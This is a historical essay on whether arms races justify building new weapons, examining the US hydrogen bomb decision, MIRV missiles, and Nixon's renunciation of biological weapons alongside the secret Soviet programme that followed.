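| November 1955 | First Soviet two-stage bomb | Two-stage | A few megatons |

Mike used liquid deuterium, which had to stay colder than −250 °C and needed a refrigeration plant the size of a small laboratory, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014). Bravo used lithium deuteride, a solid that needs no cooling. The General Advisory Committee heard a preliminary figure of 14 megatons for Bravo's yield, compared with an expected 2 to 8. Fallout from the test reached the people of nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Building the weapon was therefore dangerous even without a war, and that danger also has to be counted under the third premise.

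How close the race was depends on which Soviet test is compared with Mike. The fairer comparison is with the Soviet two-stage bomb, which came three years later. Strauss instead used the test of August 1953, nine months after Mike, and concluded that Truman had decided "in the very nick of time". But that device was probably weaker than King, an American bomb that used no fusion, and its design, unlike Mike's, could not be scaled up without limit.

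The Pentagon had assumed a much closer race. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, written once the American design looked likely to work, the acting defence secretary, William Foster, asked for a larger effort, arguing that the United States had to assume the Soviet programme might be level with its own. The same habit of assuming the worst when evidence was missing had inflated estimates of German physicists' progress, and would soon inflate estimates of the Soviet bomber force.

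### Would Stalin have stopped?

The first premise, that the rival was building the bomb, was true in this case. The historian David Holloway has traced organised Soviet work to 1948, when a group under the physicist Igor Tamm began to study a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet programme was therefore more than a year old when Truman made his decision. York dates the high-priority programmes in both countries to about the same time, late 1949 or early 1950. Acheson's advisers knew none of this, but agreed that they had to assume the Soviet Union was working on the bomb.

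Tamm's group included Andrei Sakharov, who became a leading designer of the Soviet bombs and later a famous dissident. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and would have carried on either way. This is strong evidence for the second premise, that the rival will go on whatever we do, because Sakharov knew the programme from the inside and had no wish to flatter the Soviet leadership. But in 1950 he was a young scientist who would not have made the decision, and he was writing decades later. Bundy also found no evidence of Soviet hesitation.

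But "whatever we do" is too strong if it means that American choices had no effect on the Soviet programme. Fuchs attended a conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946 while passing atomic secrets to Moscow, so Soviet scientists learned about the idea partly from American work. The Mike test then showed them that a much better design existed. Even if Stalin was determined to build the bomb, as Sakharov says, he could have taken years longer to get it if the Americans had not gone first.

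### Would waiting have been safe?

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have forgone the Super but worked hard on boosting and larger fission bombs. The Soviet test of August 1953 would then have taken place as it did. The United States would have been level at worst, because it would already have tested the King bomb. The Soviet test would have alarmed the American government into starting its own crash programme.

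It took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to Mike. The same interval after August 1953 leads to the spring of 1956. York thought the Americans would probably have been quicker the second time, because they would have had data from the booster test of 1951, much better computers and wider political support. His estimates for the first two-stage test on each side were:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
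|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In York's worst case, the two countries would have developed the hydrogen bomb at almost the same time. He argued that a lead of a few months would have meant little, because a country needs years to turn a prototype into a large force and the United States had more production capacity. In the case he thought most likely, the United States would have stayed ahead even if it had waited, because Soviet designers would have had no American Mike test to show them that a better design was possible, and no fallout from it to analyse.

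The weak point in this timetable is the date of the two-stage idea, since no one can predict when an insight will come. Teller and Ulam had the idea during the calculations for George, a fusion experiment of May 1951 that was part of the American response to the Soviet atomic bomb. A less urgent programme might not have included George. If the idea had come two years later than York supposed, the United States would have been about two years behind in his worst case.

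Even that would probably have been bearable. Mike had about 20 times the energy of King but could destroy only about seven times the area, so seven or eight bombs like King could have done the same damage. The United States also had a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs. The Soviet Union would have gained something, because it had few long-range bombers and the new weapon would have let one aircraft do the work of many. But it could not have attacked without expecting devastating retaliation. York concluded that the common belief that disaster would have followed if Truman had held back was "almost surely wrong".

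Bundy accepts this on technical grounds but not on political ones. He thinks any president who had stayed out of the race would have suffered the heaviest political damage if the Soviets then appeared to make a breakthrough. He is probably right, and the uproar might also have pushed the country into worse decisions. Still, the Joint Chiefs had called coming second intolerable for the United States, not for the president's party, and the evidence on national security is against the third premise.

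Coffey argues that restraint would have made no real difference, because the Soviet Union would eventually have built the bomb and the United States would then have done the same. This is compatible with York's view that waiting was safe, but they disagree about whether a delay was worth having. York hoped a delay might have lasted until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. He thought the chance of this leading to an agreement was much less than even, but that the possible benefit was worth a small risk.

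### Could a test ban have worked?

Bundy believes Truman made the right choice among the options he was given, but that he was given too few. With some hindsight, he proposes an alternative based on Fermi and Rabi's idea, an agreement that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would set off a fusion explosion large enough to release debris into the atmosphere. Theoretical work could have continued. Each side could have watched for the other's tests with the methods that had revealed the Soviet atomic bomb, so the ban would not have needed inspectors on Soviet soil, whom Moscow had refused to accept when it rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

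The General Advisory Committee had supplied the technical basis for this when it wrote that only an actual test could show whether a design worked. A country that could not test would have had no hydrogen bomb it could rely on. If a country had prepared in secret and then tested anyway, its rival would probably have known very soon, and York's dates suggest that the rival could have caught up before the cheater had a large force.

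A test ban would have been awkward to define. A ban on all thermonuclear explosions would apparently have stopped the booster tests, which even the Super's opponents strongly favoured. Exempting boosted bombs would have required a line between them and hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet device of August 1953 fell somewhere in between.

The larger doubt is whether Stalin would have agreed, and Bundy does not claim that he would. Sakharov's judgement is discouraging, but it concerned restraint by one side, so it doesn't settle how Stalin would have answered an offer that bound both. The fourth premise, that no checkable agreement was available in time, is therefore unproven. A way of checking existed, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have agreed, because neither government ever raised the subject with the other. No official studied Fermi and Rabi's proposal for Truman, and the two physicists,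 who had agreed to keep the report secret, did not lobby for it.

The proposed ban also had to come before the first successful test if it was to keep the weapon out of the world. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, saw this early in 1952 and privately urged the government to postpone the test. He got as far as Acheson, who would not try to change the plan. By then the programme had a design that worked on paper and strong support in Washington, and Bundy thinks Acheson was almost surely right that nobody could have stopped it. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of a ban. He did hear a separate suggestion to wait until after the presidential election, but he dismissed it as letting politics interfere with national security, and the test, code-named Mike, went ahead three days before the vote.

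## Why does work continue after its first reason has gone?

Support in Washington defeated Bush's plea to postpone the hydrogen bomb test. The same kind of support can keep a large project going after the danger that justified it has passed, as two American projects seem to show. The United States began work on the atomic bomb to counter a German bomb, which turned out not to exist. Missiles that could each hit several targets were meant to get past Soviet missile defences, but the United States kept deploying them after a treaty had limited those defences.

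### Los Alamos, 1944–1945

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. He had joined the project because he wanted to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he recalled that he stopped fearing Germany would finish first once he saw how long the bomb was taking the Americans. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

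When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove the details, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues therefore never heard his real argument for leaving, the only one that anyone had acted on.

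Rotblat talked with other scientists about why they stayed, both before he left and long afterwards. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that saying so would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

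None of the reasons Rotblat listed was the racing argument that the Soviet Union would build a bomb if America stopped.

Historians have questioned parts of Rotblat's story. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project pushed him out. French scientists who had worked for it in Canada wanted to return to Paris, where their former chief was a known Communist, and General Groves objected. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, could simplify the dispute by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. Rotblat warned readers that he had left out personal matters of some importance. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) adds that some of his own papers are inconsistent with his account.

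These doubts are mostly about why Rotblat left. They matter less for his list of his colleagues' reasons, though that list also depends on his memory alone and includes no numbers.

The purpose of the bomb was changing too. Einstein's 1939 letter was about Germany, and by the summer of 1945 the target was Japan. According to Rotblat, Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein finds this plausible but a little "too perfect". Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's post that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after that dinner, so the remark can hardly have been his main reason for leaving. In a 1998 interview, Rotblat said he had kept working because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

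Groves himself gave the story some support when he told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. His testimony is not conclusive, because by 1954 an American general had good reason to claim that he had never trusted the Soviets. But if it is true, Groves had a reason to continue that the defeat of Germany did not affect. He would have been trying to get ahead of a rival that had barely started, not acting out of fear of coming second.

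The clearest sign that other scientists saw the change is a petition that Leo Szilard, who had helped to write Einstein's letter, circulated in July 1945. The first version asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard) reports that it got 59 signatures at the project's Chicago laboratory and that he then rewrote it to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 70 signatures, including his own. The signers explained that they had feared a German atomic attack, that their only defence might have been to strike back with atomic bombs, and that Germany's defeat had averted this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them.

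Even scientists who said openly that the first reason had gone were now arguing only about the use of the bombs, and their petition did not ask anyone to stop building them. They also feared that rival countries would end up with uncontrolled stocks of these weapons, and thought America's lead gave it a duty to prevent this.

Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Szilard Petition*. Groves was meanwhile looking for evidence against Szilárd. In a reply printed with *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, a British minister who had once employed Szilárd at Oxford wrote that Szilárd had always had "a bee in his bonnet" about the international implications. Lists in Army files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates when their jobs ended. Gene Dannen, who published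 the documents, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate, which would mean that the scientists who feared for their careers had reason to.

### Missiles with several warheads

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. The rocket carries a small manoeuvring platform above the atmosphere. The platform releases one warhead, adjusts its course, and releases the next.

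| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Officials order MIRVs for land and submarine missiles | |
| 1968 | First flight test | |
| 1970 | Minuteman III enters service on land, with three warheads | No MIRV tests yet |
| 1971 | Poseidon enters service on submarines, with up to 14 | |
| 1975 | | First land-based MIRVs in service |
| 1978 | | First submarine MIRVs in service |

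Politicians had time to object. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) followed eight days of hearings that summer. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to ask President Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union suspend deployment of strategic nuclear weapons. The resolution was not binding, and Minuteman III entered service that year.

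The United States developed MIRVs, which are warheads carried on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. The usual justification was that the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, which might stop a single warhead but would not stop many. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited such defences on both sides. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, later recalled that officials did not really consider giving up MIRVs when this threat disappeared.

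But missile defence was only one reason for MIRVs, and apparently not the first. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, telling Congress that planners in 1961–62 had found more targets than Minuteman missiles and thought of MIRVs as a way to cover these targets with fewer missiles. In 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, testified that work on MIRVs had begun before the government knew about the Moscow defences. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, also liked MIRVs because they helped him argue that an American missile defence would be futile, since the Soviet Union could overwhelm one in the same way, and because they let him refuse the generals' requests for many more missiles. So other reasons remained when the treaty removed the public one.

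The same treaty talks could have banned MIRVs. Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* describes a struggle between State Department officials who supported a ban and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon writes in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that a government advisory committee thought each side could monitor a ban on flight tests without inspectors. The Nixon administration instead offered a ban with conditions that it knew Moscow would reject, including inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, joked that the Soviets were clever to propose banning something only the Americans had.

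The talks froze the number of missile launchers, but each launcher could hold more warheads. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 of its 1,054 land-based missiles, which roughly doubled its land-based warheads to about 2,150 without adding a missile. Its submarines eventually carried more than 5,000. The Soviet Union's larger missiles could each carry more, and some versions of its SS-18 carried eight to ten. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, the Soviet Union had far surpassed the United States in MIRVs by the early 1980s. Each superpower eventually had more than 10,000 deployed warheads.

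In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Krepon doubts that a lack of thought was the problem. He cites a July 1970 memorandum in which Kissinger warned Nixon that American land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs too, so it seems Kissinger saw the danger and accepted it.

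### Explanations from inside the project

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term *technological momentum* for the way a large technical system becomes harder to redirect as it gathers people, money and institutions with an interest in keeping it going. Los Alamos is a good example. By the time British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, the Manhattan Project was close to its full size. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official in charge of war production, warned President Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face a harsh investigation into its spending of nearly $2 billion. This was a reason to finish the bomb whatever Germany was doing. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit how many scientists heard that Germany had no bomb, so that they would keep working.

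In 1972, Herbert York went further and concluded that no administrative decision could have stopped the development of MIRVs, because engineers would have found another route. Several military projects had contributed to the technology, as had an upper stage for launching several satellites from one rocket. He concluded that the United States would have deployed MIRVs by about 1970 anyway.

*The Origin of MIRV* rejects York's argument, and its reasons are mostly convincing. Officials explicitly asked for multiple warheads, and the satellite launcher did not cause them to do so. The Soviet Union also sent a second vehicle toward Venus from a craft in orbit in the early 1960s, but this did not lead to Soviet MIRVs at the time. Developing a weapon is also a separate decision from deploying it, and President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber after years of development. But his successor revived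 it, which supports York's argument a little because it shows that a cancelled project can keep enough supporters to return.

James Kurth, a political scientist, proposed a more commercial explanation. He noticed that when a large aerospace production line neared the end of a contract, the government tended to give it another one, often for an improved version of the same product. Lockheed's submarine missiles fit this pattern, as Poseidon followed Polaris and Trident followed Poseidon. An Air Force contractor also proposed multiple warheads in 1964, just as the Navy was starting to define Poseidon. But the pattern explains why there was a new missile better than it explains why the missile carried MIRVs. MIRVs helped McNamara refuse thousands of extra missiles, which a manufacturer would presumably have welcomed. The pattern hardly applies to the atomic bomb, since Du Pont, which built the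 plutonium plant, took a fee of one dollar.

Rivalry between the armed services shaped the bargaining over MIRVs but did little to drive their development. Graham Allison, another political scientist, described government decisions as the result of bargaining between agencies that want different things, and Ted Greenwood studied MIRVs in this way. In an essay in Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), Brendan Green and Austin Long draw on Greenwood to show that much of the Air Force at first resisted MIRVs. Some officers saw them as a complicated gadget and distrusted them, and others realised that MIRVs would weaken their case for more missiles. The Air Force turned to MIRVs only when that case was hopeless. Most naval officers cared more about ships, and feared that Poseidon would take money from them. Civilians in the Pentagon had to press both services to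 accept the new missiles. Rivalry mattered even less at Los Alamos, which the Army controlled.

Scientists may keep working out of curiosity, which needs no institution behind it. Oppenheimer told his security hearing in 1954 that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded. He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, but he said the same had been true of the atomic bomb. This is almost exactly the reason Rotblat heard most often from colleagues who stayed on the atomic bomb project. Curiosity can keep a scientist working for another six months, but it is a poor explanation for building hundreds of copies of a missile that already works.

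In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that missiles became more accurate because people pursued accuracy, often against colleagues who did not want it, and not as a natural result of technical progress. Accuracy made MIRVs dangerous to an enemy's own missiles, which sat in hardened underground silos. *The Origin of MIRV* cites a calculation for a 50-kiloton warhead, accurate enough that half of such warheads would land within an eighth of a mile of their target. One would have about a 62% chance of destroying a moderately strong silo, and three would have a 95% chance.

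The development of Poseidon supports him. As Green and Long tell it, Pentagon civilians wanted a missile that could destroy hardened targets, but the Navy's missile office feared the technical risk and a fight with the Air Force. Its head promised to double the accuracy of Polaris, but only as a "goal", so that nobody could blame him if he failed. He also secured a much smaller warhead than the civilians wanted. Congressional opponents of such weapons then pressed Nixon into disavowing any plan to attack Soviet missiles, and he dropped a guidance system that would have corrected the missile's course by sighting a star. For the next missile, Trident I, the civilians asked for the same accuracy as Poseidon at twice the range, which the Navy could achieve only by adopting star sighting after all. The civilians did not openly require high accuracy until Trident II, which went to sea in 1990.

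Congress and the Navy delayed improvements in missile accuracy for years, which counts against the idea that nobody could have stopped missiles from improving. But the people who wanted greater accuracy kept asking for it and eventually got it.

### The Soviet missiles were real

Green and Long think it is mostly a mistake to look for causes inside the United States, as all these explanations do. They argue that domestic politics did more to hinder accurate missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) than to help them, and that presidents kept pushing for them because of the Soviet Union. During the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new long-range missiles a year. Kissinger called MIRVs "our counterweight", and Laird later wrote that Congress was too hostile to military spending to pay for anything else. Krepon largely agrees, naming the Soviet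 challenge and the wish to target Soviet forces as the two main causes. He thinks technology explains the timing better than the scale.

The Soviet arms buildup is a good explanation for why Nixon kept MIRVs, but a poor one for why the United States began developing them. In the early 1960s the United States had about ten times as many strategic missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union, and the expected missile gap had turned out not to exist. Soviet production did not reach the American rate of 1960 until about 1966, two years after the decision to develop MIRVs. Green and Long take most of their evidence from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations, when the project was already well advanced and the Soviet threat had grown. A project can acquire a better reason after it has begun, and someone who looks only at the later years may mistake that reason for the original one.

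Some of the later worry was about appearances. President Carter's intelligence chief, Stansfield Turner, wrote privately that he did not think the growing vulnerability of American missiles would tempt the Soviets to attack. But he thought it unacceptable for them, and perhaps for America's allies, to believe that the Soviet Union was superior. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that new weapons reassured allies, who might otherwise have built their own bombs, and won over domestic sceptics of arms treaties. On this view, the treaties helped to produce the new weapons. Kissinger complained that the military had stopped objecting to the talks once it saw that the talks could help it grow.

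The Soviet programme was partly a response to the American one. In the same book as Green and Long, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin write that Soviet leaders built MIRVs chiefly to match the American lead. They believe that limits in the late 1960s or early 1970s would have made the rivalry far less intense. This weakens the claim that the Soviet Union would have continued its programme whatever the United States did, but it does not show that Soviet leaders would have accepted a ban before catching up. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, doubted that they would have agreed to ban MIRVs and sharply limit missile defences together. But a ban on flight tests in 1969 would at least have meant giving up a weapon the Soviets had not begun to test.

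The United States eventually took the extra warheads off its land-based missiles. Peterson (2016), in *The Second Coming of MIRVs*, credits the Obama administration with returning each Minuteman III to one warhead, to reduce the incentive for any country to strike first. By then the missile had been in service for more than forty years, and China had begun to put several warheads on its own missiles.

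## What happened when one country stopped on its own?

On 25 November 1969, while his administration was preparing to deploy missiles with several warheads, President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, which are used to spread disease, usually with bacteria or viruses. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to promise the same. This is the clearest case of a great power stopping alone, and at first sight it supports the racing argument, because the Soviet Union went on to expand its programme in secret.

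### Nixon's decision

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a review of chemical and biological weapons in May 1969. The government was under pressure because nerve gas from an Army test had killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, and other countries were criticising the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a biological capability, but the president's science advisers and most of the civilian officials wanted to give it up.

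Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, described one of the main arguments for stopping in an interview for PBS's *Plague War*. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so officials judged it "absolutely foolish" to continue with biological weapons as well. Biological weapons are also slow and hard to control, since victims take days to fall ill and a change of wind can spoil an attack. Meselson argued at the time that a rich country with a nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain by showing poorer ones how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

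Meselson calls the idea that the weapons didn't work a myth, and says that nobody he knew with knowledge of the programme doubted that they could kill people. Jonathan Tucker, a weapons specialist who wrote a history of the decision, similarly says in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of effort had paid off. So the United States gave up weapons its army could have used, which makes this a better test of restraint than the abandonment of a failed project would be.

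Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Nixon was also interested in the good publicity. His decision did not at first cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce and that chemists can sometimes make in a laboratory. The Army could have called them chemicals and kept them. Nixon included toxins in February 1970, and Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson with persuading him. The United States then destroyed its stocks and converted its factories, but continued research on defences such as vaccines.

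### The convention and the Soviet programme

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The British draft banned research and provided for inspections, but the two superpowers agreed on a text that did neither (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspectors on its territory (Cross 2021), and the American negotiator, James Leonard, called the result a "gentleman's agreement". Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. For more than twenty years, it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction (CISSM 2013).

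Before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership had already decided to break it. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons work. The expanded programme was meant to use genetic engineering, which Western biologists were just inventing, to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme after interviewing many of its former scientists, date its start to 1928. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

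Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business but answered to the military. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military laboratories and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people. According to Leitenberg, at least seven or eight of its plants were ready for mobilisation and could have begun making thousands of tons of agent between them within a year of an order to prepare for war.

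In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over a residential area. At least 68 people died, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years Meselson found this plausible. He could not take a team to the city until 1992, when they mapped the victims and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The outbreak was the most visible evidence of the programme that outsiders got in its first decade, and it could still be explained innocently.

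Defectors confirmed that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, fled to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his ministers as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about it, but he kept denying that it existed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* reports that Soviet officials decided to continue the concealment even though they knew a defector was talking.

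Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, under American pressure, and promised to end it. That September, after more defections, Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, so nobody could say whether offensive work had stopped.

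### Why the Soviet Union went on

Many people in the Soviet programme believed, or at least heard, that the Americans had never stopped. Every former scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, claimed that American work was continuing and that the Soviet Union had to match it. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that Soviet officials took Nixon's announcement for a hoax. Alibek joined only in 1975, so his account is weak evidence about the Soviet decision itself, and *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (Los Angeles Times) raises doubts about how many of his other claims rest on direct knowledge.

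The United States did let some Soviet officials see the Army's former laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research centre. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial, but by then the Soviet decision was already months old. A few visits to closed laboratories could not have disproved the usual Soviet theory anyway. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the theory was that the Americans had closed their military sites and moved the work to universities and private companies.

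American agencies made this disbelief easier. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a secret American biological programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until early 1971, and the government ended the operation by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000) brought the deception to wide attention and asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

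Historians are unsure how much harm the deception did. In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call it a bad mistake and think it may have led the Soviet Union to expand its production of anthrax weapons. But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. These views are compatible, since a false report could have increased anthrax production without being the reason for the programme. Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and on the lack of any mention of the deception in the party documents he had seen. The interviews are more useful evidence than the documents, which date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision. The false messages were sent from late 1969 to mid-1971, while Soviet leaders were making that decision.

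The programme's promoters had their own reasons for supporting it. By the late 1960s Soviet biological weapons research was doing so badly that, according to one of its scientists, the military command considered closing it. Some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, which was also Meselson's argument. Soviet biology was backward because the state had suppressed genetics for a generation, while Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected it.

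Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and well-connected biochemist, wanted money to catch up with the West. He is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits the quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the person who had done most to win the leaders over. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military programme since the 1950s and did not want to lose it. In 1974 a public decree followed the secret one and funded modern biology in civilian medicine, farming and industry.

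Unlike Los Alamos, which kept working through momentum after Germany's defeat, the Soviet biological weapons programme had little momentum in 1969. People outside the programme revived it because an arms programme was the easiest way to pay for science. Their case still depended on claims about the United States. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders by warning that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new germs. He also thinks Smirnov told doubtful generals that the Americans had lied about stopping. He infers much of this because the military archives remain closed.

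The Soviet Union continued its programme after the United States stopped, but it is less clear that it would have continued whatever the United States did. On the one hand, the programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, and a large share of the scientists interviewed thought its main target was China, a target the American decision did not affect. On the other hand, Garthoff found an index entry for a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match a successful American programme. If that is typical, Soviet leaders did respond to American work, and in 1971 they were responding to work that no longer existed. If they could have verified that the United States had stopped, Smirnov would not have had his best argument, though it is unknown whether he would then have lost the debate.

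### Was the United States less safe?

Even if a rival carries on, stopping is a mistake only if it leaves a country worse off than continuing would have. There is surprisingly little evidence that the United States was worse off for giving up its germ weapons.

The Soviet weapons could not easily reach America. They were spray tanks for medium bombers and bombs that scattered small bomblets, and Alaska was the only American state within range. America's European allies and China were in more danger. Leitenberg found no evidence for the biological missile warheads that others have reported. Although Soviet scientists had genetically modified many germs, the stockpile in 1990 still held only older, unmodified strains.

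An American stockpile would not have given much protection either. Anthrax bombs could not block an anthrax attack. They could only threaten retaliation, which the United States could already do with thousands of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could not use its programme to frighten anyone because it had to pretend the programme did not exist, so its weapons were useful only in a war. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet planners had in mind a nuclear war, after which smallpox or plague would kill Americans who had survived the missiles. An American stockpile would have made little difference to those survivors.

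Another decade of American research might even have helped the Soviet programme, because it would have given Soviet scientists more to copy. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work before 1969. The Soviet Union also seems to have copied American bomblets from technical reports that the Pentagon had carelessly published.

The best argument against stopping alone is that it can lead to complacency. Another specialist interviewed by PBS described the danger of "going to sleep" once a government has a piece of paper that seems to remove the problem. He thought Nixon's decision had also encouraged people to believe the weapons were useless and so to assume the Soviet Union would not bother with them. This argument has some merit. Zilinskas writes that the NATO countries would have been badly prepared for an attack on their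 livestock and crops. An escape of smallpox from a Soviet laboratory would also have threatened everybody. But the United States could have addressed these dangers with better vaccines, more intelligence and harder questions after Sverdlovsk, without making any weapons. Its mistake was neglecting to watch the Soviet Union, which was a separate choice from stopping its own program.

The case supports fairly well the racing argument's premise that the rival will continue, but it counts against the premise that coming second is worse than both sides having the weapon. The United States could do without its programme because it had a substitute.

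### The nuclear-powered bomber and Pluto

The United States has also dropped weapons in the middle of an arms race because they were not worth the money. From 1946 it tried to build a bomber powered by a nuclear reactor. The reactor would heat the air passing through the engines, and the aircraft could stay up for days. But the crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor, and a crash would scatter radioactive material. Between 1955 and 1957 the Air Force flew a converted bomber 47 times with a working reactor on board, but the reactor never powered the engines.

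On 1 December 1958 the magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, and the aircraft it described was a new bomber with ordinary jet engines. President Eisenhower said there was no reliable evidence for the claim, but supporters of the American project used it to demand a faster programme. This was a year after Sputnik, during the scare about missiles, and anyone who believed the report had good reason to think that stopping would leave the United States behind.

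President Kennedy cancelled the project in March 1961, after fifteen years and about $1 billion. He told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. The Soviet Union put a reactor in a bomber that year, but the reactor did not power the aircraft either, and the Soviets later gave up too. Missiles and refuelled bombers could already do the job. The first premise was therefore half true, since the rival was doing research but was nowhere near a working bomber, and the United States lost nothing by waiting to find out.

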